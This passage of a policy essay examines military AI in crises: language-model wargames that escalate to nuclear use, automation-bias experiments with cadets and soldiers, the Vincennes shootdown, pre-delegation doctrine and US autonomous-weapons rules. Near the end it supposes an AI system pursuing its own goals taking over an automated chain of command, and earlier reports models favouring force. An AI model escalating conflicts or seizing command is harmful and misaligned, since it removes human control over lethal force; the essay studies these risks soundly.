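If League and Dawson are right, the result is not especially reassuring either, because a government in a crisis nearly always has a goal, and its staff would put that goal into the question. Even if nobody had built the model to be warlike, an officer in A who asks how to "restore control of the strait" may get a very different list from one who asks how to protect the convoy without starting a war.

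Panda and Reddie also think it is a mistake to treat these games as evidence about human wars, because wargames exist to study human judgement and a game between language models yields data about language models. League and Dawson accept this but argue that the models deserve study in their own right, since future decisions may come from teams of people and machines. For the question of whether AI advice leans towards force, League and Dawson have the stronger argument. But playing a national leader is a different task from advising a staff officer, and good results on one may not carry over to the other.

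### An experiment that could settle it

Most of these explanations can be tested at little cost. League and Dawson propose using one model and one scenario and separately varying the two things they had changed together: whether players write their own moves or choose from a menu, and whether they set their own goals or receive them. They estimate that this would take a few hundred runs. The researchers would need a version of the model that its developer cannot update during the study.

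The dispute over Payne's scenarios is a reason to add the prompt as a third factor. One version would describe the crisis neutrally, and the other would add Payne's warnings that allies are watching and that weakness invites attack. Two versions each of the prompt, the menu and the goal would make eight combinations.

Varying one factor at a time would not be enough, because factors can strengthen each other. Each invented figure below is the share of runs of a game with the neutral prompt in which somebody uses a nuclear weapon.

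| | Players set their own goals | Players must win the dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Players write their own moves | 5% | 20% |
| Players choose from a menu | 10% | 80% |

From the top left, changing only the menu raises the rate by 5 points, and changing only the goal raises it by 15. Adding both increases to the starting rate would suggest 25 per cent for a game with both changes, but the real rate is 80 per cent. A menu that lists nuclear strikes might do little harm until a player badly needs to win.

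Running each of the eight combinations 50 times would take 400 runs. If the true rate in a combination were about 50 per cent, the estimate would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish 20 per cent from 80 but not 45 from 55. The researchers could estimate the average effect of each factor more precisely, with a margin of about 10 points, because they could compare 200 runs with another 200.

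Running the same eight combinations on several other models would show how much the results depend on the model. If Claude escalated in all eight and GPT-5.2 in only two, the models' dispositions would matter a great deal. If every model escalated only when told to win, the staff who write the prompts could do much to control the risk. If models escalated only when given a menu of options, the results Rivera and Payne reported would largely reflect the menus they supplied.

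Changing the training text is harder, because the model has already been trained by the time anyone can use it. Researchers could instead take two copies of a model that its developer has released for others to modify. They would train one further on writing about restraint and the ending of wars, train the other on the same amount of unrelated text, and run both through the game. If the first copy escalated much less than the second, that would be considerable evidence for Panda and Reddie's explanation.

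Researchers should define the outcome carefully before the first run, or the argument over the 95 per cent figure will recur. They should count threats separately from strikes, accidents separately from deliberate choices, and the first use of a nuclear weapon separately from a reply. Menu moves come with labels, but free-form moves need a judge to classify them, so the same judges should classify both kinds without knowing which version they came from.

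The scenario should also be unfamiliar to the model. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened earlier in the game, which suggests the model was repeating history instead of responding to the situation.

Running a simulation more times will not reveal a bias that every run shares. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. Researchers need a comparison from outside the model, most obviously with people playing the same game under the same rules, as Lamparth and colleagues (2024) arranged for a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The game would have to allow a settlement, and the researchers would have to record how often players offer one and how often the other side accepts.

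## Whether human operators correct the machine or follow it

If a language model recommends a nuclear strike, somebody still has to act on the advice, and governments rely heavily on that person. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think these systems have escaped scrutiny because officials presume that software that only advises leaves human judgement intact. That is true only if people notice when the software is wrong. Researchers have recently begun to test whether they do, using soldiers and officers as well as civilians.

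### Two opposite errors

An operator with automation bias may follow a machine that is wrong, or fail to act because the machine has raised no alarm. An operator with algorithm aversion may overrule a machine that is right.

A supervisor who misses most of the machine's errors gives little protection, and one who catches most of them can still do harm by overruling correct identifications. Suppose a machine identifies 1,000 radar contacts and gets 100 wrong. The supervisor catches 60 of the errors and misses 40. She also overrules 5 per cent of the 900 correct identifications, which adds 45 errors. The total is 85, slightly fewer than the machine's 100. Now suppose an improved machine gets only 20 wrong. At the same rates, she catches 12 errors, misses 8 and adds 49, for a total of 57, nearly three times as many as the machine would have made alone.

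If *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors she catches and *r* the share of its correct answers she overrules, she helps only when

*e* × *c* > (1 − *e*) × *r*.

This counts all errors equally, which a crisis does not. How dangerous each error is depends on what the machine has reported.

| | Operator follows a wrong machine | Operator overrules a right machine |
|---|---|---|
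| Machine reports a threat | Fires on something harmless | Holds fire and may lose the ship |
| Machine reports no threat | Misses a real attack | Fires on something harmless |

Most arguments for keeping a human in the loop concern cases where the machine reports a false attack and the operator believes it, as the Patriot crews did in 2003 (top left of the table). An operator who distrusts machines is useful in these cases because she may refuse to fire, but her distrust is dangerous when the machine correctly reports that there is no attack.

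### The *Vincennes*

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser shot the airliner down, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's combat system, Aegis, recorded the aircraft climbing and sending a civilian identification code, but members of the crew reported that it was descending towards them, and one reported a military code.

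Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, use the case to show that algorithm aversion can kill. They write that Aegis correctly identified a civilian airliner and the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. This account is a little too simple, because Aegis had the right altitude and code but the crew had to work out what they meant. The ship's main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing, so operators had to compare one altitude reading with the next. The crew seem to have misread the data rather than distrusted the machine. The Navy's investigators thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of the data might have played a major part.

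The difference affects the remedy. Teaching the crew to trust Aegis more would have achieved little if they already believed they were reporting what it showed. A better radar would not have helped either, because the radar data were already correct.

### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting, surveyed 9,000 adults from the general public, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China and Russia. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own country's forces or an adversary's. They answered, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

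People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those with a little background relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overrate what they know. But the group with the most background was not very expert. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both of the survey's factual questions about AI correctly, so the result for that group depends mostly on what people had heard about AI and whether they had used it.

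Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Each person had five practice rounds and then ten real ones, with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. The researchers chose at random whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human, whether they described the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in testing, and whether the advice was right.

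The main results come from the five easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds (20 of 516), and the public did so in 9.0 per cent (143 of 1,592). These totals appear to include rounds in which the advice was right. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age, sex and practice scores, they estimated that 8.3 per cent of cadets and 18.2 per cent of the public would follow it.

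Neither figure includes people who had already made the same mistake as the algorithm. In practice, cadets identified 77 per cent of aircraft correctly. If they did equally well in the easier rounds, then of every 100 wrong pieces of advice, about 23 would go to cadets who were already wrong and about 8 would persuade cadets who had been right, so the cadets would pass on about 31 errors and stop 69. The public scored only 52 per cent in practice, little better than guessing, and the same calculation gives 66 errors passed on and 34 stopped. These estimates are rough, because the practice rounds had no time limit and people may have improved afterwards. But they suggest cadets would be a real safeguard on this task and untrained people might not be.

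### Did people really reject good advice?

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, far more often than either group accepted wrong advice. They conclude that training reduced automation bias but not algorithm aversion.

The figure for aversion is probably much too high. The researchers counted advice as followed only if the participant switched answers. They write that they looked at advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, but the number of rounds is too high for that. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and an algorithm as adviser in four of the nine conditions, there should have been about 524 rounds with algorithmic advice, and they analysed 516. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, learned that the algorithm agreed and kept the answer therefore seems to count as having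 rejected correct advice.

That would explain why cadets "rejected" so much correct advice. They did so in 44.4 per cent of all rounds, but only about half the advice was correct, so they "rejected" nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. The researchers also acknowledge that participants may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust the algorithm. The experiment provides decent evidence on automation bias but little on algorithm aversion.

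It is also unclear why the cadets did better. They knew more about AI than the public sample, but in the adjusted comparison neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. West Point's training is a plausible cause. The difference could also arise because the cadets were volunteers (45 per cent of those invited) or because most people first encountered ChatGPT between the two surveys.

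Cadets were also about as likely to change their answer on advice from a human analyst as on advice from an algorithm. If that holds more widely, some of what researchers call automation bias is a general willingness to take advice.

### Soldiers who preferred a human analyst

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), a paper in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, reports two experiments that tested a replica of a decision-support system armed forces use to select targets on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The participants showed algorithm aversion rather than the automation bias that many critics fear, especially when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage.

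In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, Shereshevsky (2026) describes what appears to be the same research, conducted with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software. Giving them more detailed information removed the difference. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

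The study's most important limitation for crises is that it compares how willing people were to approve strikes, not how well they chose. A soldier who approves fewer strikes on a machine's advice may be turning down good targets or bad ones. Aversion to the machine's advice is a mistake only if the software deserves as much trust as the human analyst. Explanations that remove this aversion may make soldiers more accurate, or only more willing to fire.

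The soldier's mood may matter too. According to a reader of *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, the paper found that people with stronger feelings of vengeance towards the adversary approved more strikes. Such feelings would be common in a crisis that has already killed people.

Senior American officers also say they are wary of AI. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Each officer rated nine hypothetical military AI systems that differed in nine respects, such as precision, autonomy and the number of civilians killed. In this design, called a conjoint experiment, researchers vary all the features at random to estimate how much each one matters.

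Lushenko converted the officers' five-point trust ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. The highest level of civilian deaths lowered trust by 0.31 compared with the lowest, or more than one point on the original scale. Maximum precision raised trust by 0.11 over moderate precision, and full autonomy lowered it by 0.09 compared with shared control. International regulation raised it by about 0.1. One officer wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is."

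Whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference to officers' trust in it. This is mildly reassuring for those who fear that rivalry will push officers into trusting machines too early. But Robert Work worried that a government might hand decisions to machines because its rival had done so, even if it did not trust them, and a survey of trust cannot rule that out.

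Lushenko asked about strategic decisions, but the scenario described Army forces using a new AI technology in a large war. The survey also gave the officers no mistakes to catch. It therefore measures what would make them accept a system, which is only indirect evidence of whether they would overrule it in a crisis.

### Surveys and live operations

The best-known account of operators at war suggests they are much less cautious. According to press reports quoted in *Black Box Warfare*, the Israeli system Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the Gaza war, and many operators approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Rautenbach notes that such claims come from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers and remain largely unverified. Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of approvals within seconds were probably wrong and that the system's use reflected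 the confidence levels commanders chose to accept.

The reports and the experiments could both be right. A soldier who doubts an algorithm in a survey may still approve its targets quickly in a war if a commander has told him to, or if 200 more are waiting. In that case, asking soldiers whether they trust machines would reveal little about how carefully they check the targets.

The aircraft experiment probably made bad advice easier to resist than it would be in service. Participants gave their own answer before they received the advice, whereas an operator at a targeting screen often sees the machine's label first. About half the advice was wrong, so a participant who checked the pictures had reason to become suspicious. Real systems are seldom wrong that often. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that people accepted bad advice more often when the automation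 was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Making a system more accurate gives its operators less practice at spotting errors, which is a problem for designers. An operator who checks 100 targets a day will on average meet one error a day if the system is 99 per cent accurate, but only one every 100 days if it is 99.99 per cent accurate. The more accurate system is also the kind that Lushenko's officers said they would trust most.

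The stakes were also low. Cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for taking part, and they were in no danger. Lushenko acknowledges that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lost sleep of a real crisis. The experiments do not show whether fear makes people more or less likely to follow a machine. Existing research suggests that time pressure increases reliance on machines, but the crew of the *Vincennes* departed from correct data when they had only minutes to act.

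In the spring of 2026, an intelligence report produced with AI assistance reportedly wrongly identified a Chinese ship as carrying components for nuclear weapons, which nearly led to an American operation to board it. *'More Dangerous Than Nuclear Weapons'*, an article in the Western Journal, a conservative American news site, attributes this account to the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense. Justin Lynch of the Special Competitive Studies Project said that public reports suggested an analyst had used a chatbot. The sourcing is thin, and it is unclear who noticed the error or how late. If the account is accurate, at least one person passed on a machine's mistake, and somebody later stopped it before it caused an incident between two nuclear powers. This may be a real case of automation bias in a crisis.

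Fewer people may also be in a position to catch such a mistake. Kahn and colleagues describe how about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven system, matched a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000. Many of the 2,000 were not there to question targets, but some would have.

Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Synthesized Command & Control* that by the time a person has to approve or reject a machine's recommendation for a particular strike, it is already too late for human control. This seems too strong as a general claim, since a last-moment veto can still save a ship. But it fits cases in which the operator cannot see the choices that produced the recommendation. Operators may also run out of time, as critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can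 authenticate, critics warn*). Commanders largely decide how many seconds an operator gets.

### Advice that nobody can check

The cadets could compare the algorithm's advice with a picture of the aircraft, but an officer whose software recommends seizing an island has no such picture. Nobody will know for certain whether a blockade would have worked better, so she cannot easily learn from experience when the software is wrong.

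Good results on identifying targets are therefore weak evidence about strategic choices. Higher stakes tend to make people more cautious about algorithms, and decisions about war have the highest stakes. But people also rely more on advice when they are short of time or unsure of themselves, as leaders are in a crisis. None of the experiments above tested how officers respond to a recommendation to escalate. The cadets' results do not show that a military staff would resist forceful advice from a model, and CSIS's *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision* found that some models give more forceful advice than others.

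Researchers could test this by giving officers the same crisis and a scale of responses from 0 (withdraw) to 100 (nuclear attack). One group would receive no advice, another would receive advice to escalate, and a third would receive advice to hold back. Suppose officers without advice choose 40 on average. If advice to escalate moves the average to 55 and advice to hold back moves it to 25, officers follow the machine in both directions, and the effect on a crisis depends on which model the ministry buys. If the averages are 55 and 38, officers follow advice to escalate but barely respond to advice to hold back, so even AI advisers that recommended each equally often would make crises worse.

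A fourth group should receive the same advice to escalate, in the same words, from a human colleague. If that group also moved to 55, the danger would come from forceful advice in general, and the machine would matter mainly because it can give such advice to every headquarters at once.

### What training and displays change

The evidence for training is encouraging but indirect. Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public, but they weren't randomly assigned to West Point, so training may not explain the difference. Horowitz and Kahn's curve also suggests that a little training could lead people who are wary of AI to rely on it too much. That would matter for a tool such as GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, which has roughly 3 million users according to The Western Journal. Most of them are unlikely to receive anything like a cadet's education.

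Claims about a system's test performance can strongly affect trained users. Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested, while the comparable public sample hardly responded to the description. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that cadets match their trust to the evidence. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Cadets would benefit from an accurate label, but a false one would mislead them more easily. For example, a warning system tested in quiet years might still be rated highly in a crisis, when it is less reliable.

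The effects of explanations are less predictable. When Israeli personnel were given more information about the data behind a target, they became as willing to rely on software as on human analysts. Kahn and colleagues cite other research in which explanations that were too simple or too hard to follow made misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who knew little about AI.

Making operators consider an alternative before they act is the least tested remedy in these military studies. An officer might have to record her own identification before seeing the machine's, or name the most likely harmless explanation for a radar contact. According to Kahn and colleagues, Romeo and Conti's review of research on automation bias found that the most effective designs prompt people to verify the machine's output independently. The aircraft experiment made everyone answer before receiving advice,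 but it had no group that received the advice first, so it cannot show how much answering first helped.

Naming an alternative explanation may not be enough. Someone in the *Vincennes*'s combat centre called out that the aircraft might be a commercial flight, and the captain acknowledged it, but the crew still believed they were under attack. A rule requiring someone to read out the aircraft's altitude twice, a few seconds apart, might have done more, because the second reading would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

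## How command doctrine uses the time that machines save

Reading out an aircraft's altitude twice takes only a few seconds, but commanders have to allow for those seconds in advance. They do so through doctrine, which also determines who gets the time that software saves.

### Who gets the saved minutes

In the earlier missile-warning example, software that confirmed a launch four minutes sooner left the president 14 of the 20 minutes before impact instead of ten, assuming her deadline stayed the same. Suppose the war plan instead gives her ten minutes from the end of the briefing. The briefing now ends at minute 6 instead of minute 10, so she must decide by minute 16 instead of minute 20. She still has ten minutes to think, but her missiles leave four minutes earlier.

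Planners would have a reason for such a rule, because a missile that leaves its silo sooner is more likely to escape the attack. But satellites usually detect a launch first, and ground radars can check the satellite warning only once any warheads would be in view. If that point came at minute 17, the radars would expose a false alarm one minute after the order to launch.

Such checks matter more as software does more of the work. According to *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026), if sensors picked up a missile launch over the Korean Peninsula, the warning would probably pass through automated processing, data links and networked command systems before it reached a person. Each layer saves time but also gives an attacker another place to interfere.

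American military writers often treat speed as an advantage in itself. In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, an essay for the US National Defense University, Annett (2026) expects better and faster decisions to be decisive in war. She would still keep a human in the loop for decisions that commit a state, and she wants armed forces to assess how well their systems let leaders control escalation. It is difficult to know beforehand which decisions will commit a state, because the supervisor of a drone patrol may see one shot at a frigate as a tactical matter.

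Armed forces may not resolve this tension on their own. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird draws on the political scientist Alexander George, who saw a basic conflict between commanders' desire to fight effectively, which usually means quickly, and political leaders' need to keep control of events before a major escalation.

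### Orders written before the crisis

Leaders can pre-delegate the use of force to subordinates as well as to machines. In the late 1950s President Dwight Eisenhower authorised some senior commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency if they could not reach him. The Soviet Union later built a system that could send launch orders to its missiles even if its leaders were dead. Such arrangements give an enemy less reason to attack the leadership first, but they make a broken communications link more dangerous.

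Every autonomous weapon involves some pre-delegation, because nobody approves the individual shot. A captain can interpret vague rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire and at what. For an autonomous drone, officers have to turn those rules into settings in advance, such as the permitted targets, the area and the number of shots.

*Meaningful human command* (2023) proposes "advance control directives", in which responsible people, with expert advice and no time pressure, choose what autonomous systems may later do. These are like the written instructions a patient leaves in case she cannot speak for herself. They would let a government think its choices through before a crisis makes its officials tired or frightened.

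Time to think is not enough, however. The German general staff had years to prepare its plan, but in 1914 the Kaiser had only one deployment to choose from. Johnson also warns that replacing human critical thinking, empathy and intuition with software in strategic decisions will be destabilising. A directive written in advance has a similar weakness, because its writers cannot respond to an unexpected message from the other side, though they can include conditions for stopping.

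A state that plans to launch under attack, before the enemy's warheads land, gives up the safest response to a false alarm, which is to wait and see whether anything explodes. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. A state can instead plan to retaliate only after an attack has landed. It may then lose many of its silo-based missiles, so this plan suits states with submarines that an enemy cannot find.

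The table shows how different standing orders would affect a crisis, using the disputed strait for the first three.

| Standing order | Off-ramp that it keeps | Off-ramp that it removes |
|---|---|---|
| An officer approves every shot | The officer can refuse | None directly, but the delay may cost a ship |
| Drones may destroy whatever is firing at them | Leaders can still treat the clash as an accident | Holding fire after the first shot |
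| Drones may also attack the ship that launched the attackers | Leaders can stop further attacks | Settling the matter before sailors die |
| Launch under attack | The leader can refuse until the deadline | Waiting to see whether the alarm was false |
| Retaliate only after an attack lands | A false alarm can pass without a launch | None directly, but the state may lose missiles |

An order can also expire. A navy could let its drones defend themselves for one minute, then make them withdraw 20 miles and wait until an officer renewed their authority, so that the fight would stop unless somebody chose to continue it.

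Jamming makes this choice harder. The Belfer Center's *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan* argues that the United States needs fully autonomous weapons to defend Taiwan because they could complete missions where communications are impossible. Commanders have to decide beforehand whether a drone that loses contact should continue, wait or come home. Coming home is probably the safest setting in a crisis, but in a war an enemy could send the whole fleet home by jamming it.

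### A wargame at machine speed

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (RAND, 2020), by Yuna Huh Wong, John Yurchak and colleagues, reports a wargame set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power and the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it. All four had AI and autonomous systems. People playing the governments and commanders decided how much autonomy to give their machines, and changed these settings during the conflict to show resolve.

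In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong said her team had wondered whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring. Instead, the conflict in the game escalated until people died, and the first deaths "really raised the temperature". The machines escalated in ways the players did not expect and could not manage. Her team attributed this inadvertent escalation to the machines' speed.

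A player who increases a drone's autonomy to look determined also gives up some of her ability to stop it. Faster hardware did not force this choice of doctrine on her. The signal of determination would be harder to send in a real crisis, since a rival cannot easily see which setting a drone is on.

The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, and the researchers concluded that different mixes of people and machines could affect how a conflict escalates. Finding out which mixes are dangerous would require playing the same crisis several times with different mixes. A single game cannot show what the same players would have done without autonomous systems, and it could end in escalation even if such crises escalated only one time in five. The organisers had to judge how weapons that did not yet exist would behave.

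CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a series of crisis games from early 2023 whose design is better for making comparisons. The players had at least ten years of national security experience, and the researchers randomly varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The same method could test doctrine by giving half the teams orders to leave the minutes saved by software to the leader and the other half orders to strike earlier, with everything else the same.

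### What American rules require

The US Department of Defense's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons requires realistic testing against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures. A weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it cannot, it must end the attack or get further instructions from an operator. This may be the directive's most useful rule in a crisis, because it builds a stopping point into the weapon. How much it helps depends on the limits the commander sets, since a weapon allowed to search an entire strait for a week would seldom reach them.

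The directive does not require a person to approve each shot. When the Pentagon released it, Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said that designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate human judgment over the use of force" (Breaking Defense, 2023). A commander can exercise that judgement by deciding where and when to activate a weapon that then selects its own targets. In another Breaking Defense report, an official said that the directive does not prohibit any particular weapon system.

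The Department of Defense requires senior officials to review an autonomous weapon before its development and again before its deployment, unless it is exempt. One exemption covers supervised systems that defend crewed ships and bases against sudden attacks, where people have the least time to intervene. The deputy secretary can also waive most of the review in cases of urgent military need. Breaking Defense quotes a statement that no programme had yet been required to undergo the review, though later official comments were more ambiguous. Either nobody had proposed a weapon that needed the review, or officials had granted waivers.

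President Trump's memorandum of June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the Pentagon until early September to update the directive and "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). In a letter to Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would reduce the risks of any revision that shortened testing or limited operators' judgement. He questioned whether anyone had analysed those risks sufficiently, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). But the memorandum also called for common testing standards for high-security AI systems and training on the limits of AI (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

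Hegseth had already set the direction in January 2026 with a strategy for adopting AI faster. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, Hiebert's commentary for the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes the strategy as an order to remove bureaucratic barriers and to use AI agents for everything from planning campaigns to "kill chain execution". Some of those barriers may be pointless paperwork, but others may give people time to notice mistakes. An order to remove barriers quickly gives officials little reason to distinguish between the two.

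Suppliers can also try to set limits. Anthropic refused to license its models for mass domestic surveillance or for fully autonomous lethal weapons, at least until it could ensure that such weapons would not fire on civilians or friendly soldiers. On 27 February 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which barred it from business with military contractors, and gave the armed forces six months to remove its models. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day.

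OpenAI's head of national security said that its agreement limited the models to cloud computing, so nobody could build them directly into weapons. This limit is sensible but narrow, because a model in a distant data centre can still help choose a drone's targets. The dispute also shows that a company's refusal gives little protection when the government can buy from a competitor.

### The tempo of the Iran war

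American forces were still using Claude in their operations against Iran hours after the designation. Hiebert cites reports by The Wall Street Journal and Axios that the tasks included assessing intelligence, planning strikes and simulating battles. The model worked inside the Maven targeting system.

The AI Frontiers commentary reports more than 10,000 targets in four weeks, which is about 360 a day, or one every four minutes. Careful checking could still be possible at that rate. If each target took one reviewer 20 minutes, the work would take 120 hours a day, or 15 people on eight-hour shifts. An army that had freed hundreds of people by using Maven could assign 15 of them to review targets. If nobody reviewed targets that carefully, a lack of staff was probably not the reason.

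The public evidence does not show how much checking took place. Investigators linked the Minab school strike to outdated information, the kind of error a reviewer could catch by asking for the date of the latest picture. But one case is weak evidence about the other targets.

The number of targets is also weak evidence that AI raised the tempo. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in 30 days over Iraq in 2003 without modern AI. A sortie is not a target, but the figure shows that a rich air force could already fight very quickly. To measure what AI added, researchers would need to know how long staff took to approve a target before and after Maven, and how they used any time saved.

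The war also provides little evidence about a crisis between nuclear powers. Iran has no nuclear weapons and could not strike American forces on anything like the same scale. Laird wrote in 2020 that deciding faster than a state such as Iraq or Serbia is different from deciding faster than a nuclear-armed rival. An American staff that learned in Iran that speed works might apply the lesson in a crisis with such a rival, where speed is much more dangerous.

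### Doctrine in China and Russia

Chinese military writers expect war to speed up. Some have described a "battlefield singularity", when fighting outpaces human decisions, according to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). Their predictions are not official doctrine. Chinese purchasing is better evidence of what the armed forces want, and Georgetown University researchers have analysed thousands of procurement requests since 2022. According to Hiebert, they found prototypes for piloting uncrewed combat vehicles, tracking ships and striking targets on land, at sea and in space.

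China's diplomatic position would allow many such weapons. In 2018 China proposed that the Geneva talks define lethal autonomous weapons as those with all of several features, one of which was that nobody could stop the weapon once it had started, so a drone that an operator could switch off would fall outside the definition.

China's nuclear forces have traditionally worked slowly. Its promise not to use nuclear weapons first and its practice of storing warheads apart from missiles give its leaders time, but fast conventional fighting could use that time up. If American and Chinese drones fought over the Taiwan Strait for an hour, leaders in Beijing might begin to join warheads to missiles as a precaution, and the United States might see this as preparation for a launch.

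Russian officials have said openly that they give human control less weight. Hiebert quotes a Russian diplomat who told a United Nations debate in May 2023 that many delegations put human control first but that Russia's priorities were "somewhat different". Laird expected Russia to rely on nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles instead of matching American autonomous weapons. That forecast now looks only partly right, because Russia has used a drone in Ukraine that chose its own target.

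Russia's reliance on nuclear weapons makes its drones and its rivals' drones more dangerous. Under a condition Vladimir Putin added to the country's nuclear doctrine in November 2024, Russia might use nuclear weapons if it has reliable information that large numbers of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones have launched and crossed its border. The doctrine does not require a nuclear response. But a drone swarm's flight path could now affect a nuclear decision, and if the swarm were autonomous, its software might choose that path.

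### What governments have promised each other

The November 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear weapons was short and had no means of verification. A president with two minutes to approve a launch that software recommended would still satisfy it. A promise about time would be more useful, for example that neither state would plan to launch before two independent kinds of sensor had detected an attack.

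Wider efforts have lost some support. More than 60 countries, including the United States, backed a plan for responsible military AI at a summit in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain, only 35 of the 85 participating countries signed its successor, and the United States, China, Russia and Israel did not. Hiebert argues that middle powers should keep developing the rules until larger powers see the value of them. That is reasonable, but the rules would have little effect on a crisis between the states with the most autonomous weapons if those states had not accepted them.

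The Geneva talks continue as well. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), government experts had settled elements of a possible agreement before the November 2026 conference but not whether it would be binding. They will also recommend its legal status during their two-year extension, so a binding protocol remains possible.

Support for stronger rules is broad. Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots, a campaign coalition, counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the result and pointed to an October General Assembly committee resolution in which 163 states called for negotiations, Anews reported. But the convention works by consensus, so a few military powers can block what most states want. It also deals with weapons, so even a strong protocol might not apply to the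 software that prepares a commander's options.

Governments can restrain their own forces without waiting for an agreement. Breaking Defense reported that experts in a wargame run by the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for drones and uncrewed vessels even if China refused to follow them. The organiser, Tom Shugart, thinks that existing rules for ships and aircraft fit uncrewed systems badly. The conclusion comes from only one group of players, but it partly addresses Robert Work's worry about a less scrupulous competitor. A rule that drones must keep their distance from foreign warships in peacetime hampers a navy much less than a rule that a person must approve every shot in a war.

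### When nobody is left to refuse

Pre-delegation removes people from particular decisions. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) considers what happens when automation removes them from most of the chain of command. Soldiers generally obey, but they can question an order that makes no sense, carry it out slowly, or refuse it if it is plainly illegal. Torges regards this limited independence as a safeguard because it keeps a bad order at the top from automatically spreading to everyone below.

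Automation could gradually remove the people in a chain of command who might object to an order. In the "loyal wingman" model, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones that replace human pilots. Next, software on a lead drone might receive a broad order, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and divide it into tasks for the others. If armed forces automated every level this way, one person at the top would direct machines that carried out every order. A hacker, a coup plotter, or an AI system pursuing its own goals would then need to control only the top of the chain of command.

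Suppose A has 900 drones, with 30 officers controlling 30 each, and an attacker needs half the fleet. The attacker must deceive or recruit 15 officers. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of getting 15 is practically zero. If one program controls all the drones and the attacker has a 1 per cent chance of breaking into it, the chance of taking the whole fleet is 1 per cent. Thirty programs with the same flaw would be no safer than one, because an attacker who could break into one could break into them all.

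Torges takes three safeguards from nuclear forces, which have long put enormous power in a few people's hands.

- **Integrity of command** means that the force acts only on genuine orders. Cryptographic codes can authenticate them, much as coded locks protect some nuclear weapons.
- **Containment** limits how much of the force any one point can control and avoids flaws that all the systems share.
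- **Soundness of command** checks the order itself. More than one person must agree to it, or those who receive it can refuse on narrow grounds such as illegality.

Commanders have good reason to accept the first two because both protect their own control. They often resist the third because it limits them, and it usually requires their consent. This is a serious problem in a crisis, when the dangerous order may be genuine. A leader who believes a false alarm will send an authentic order through a secure network, and only a second person or someone further down the chain of command could stop it.

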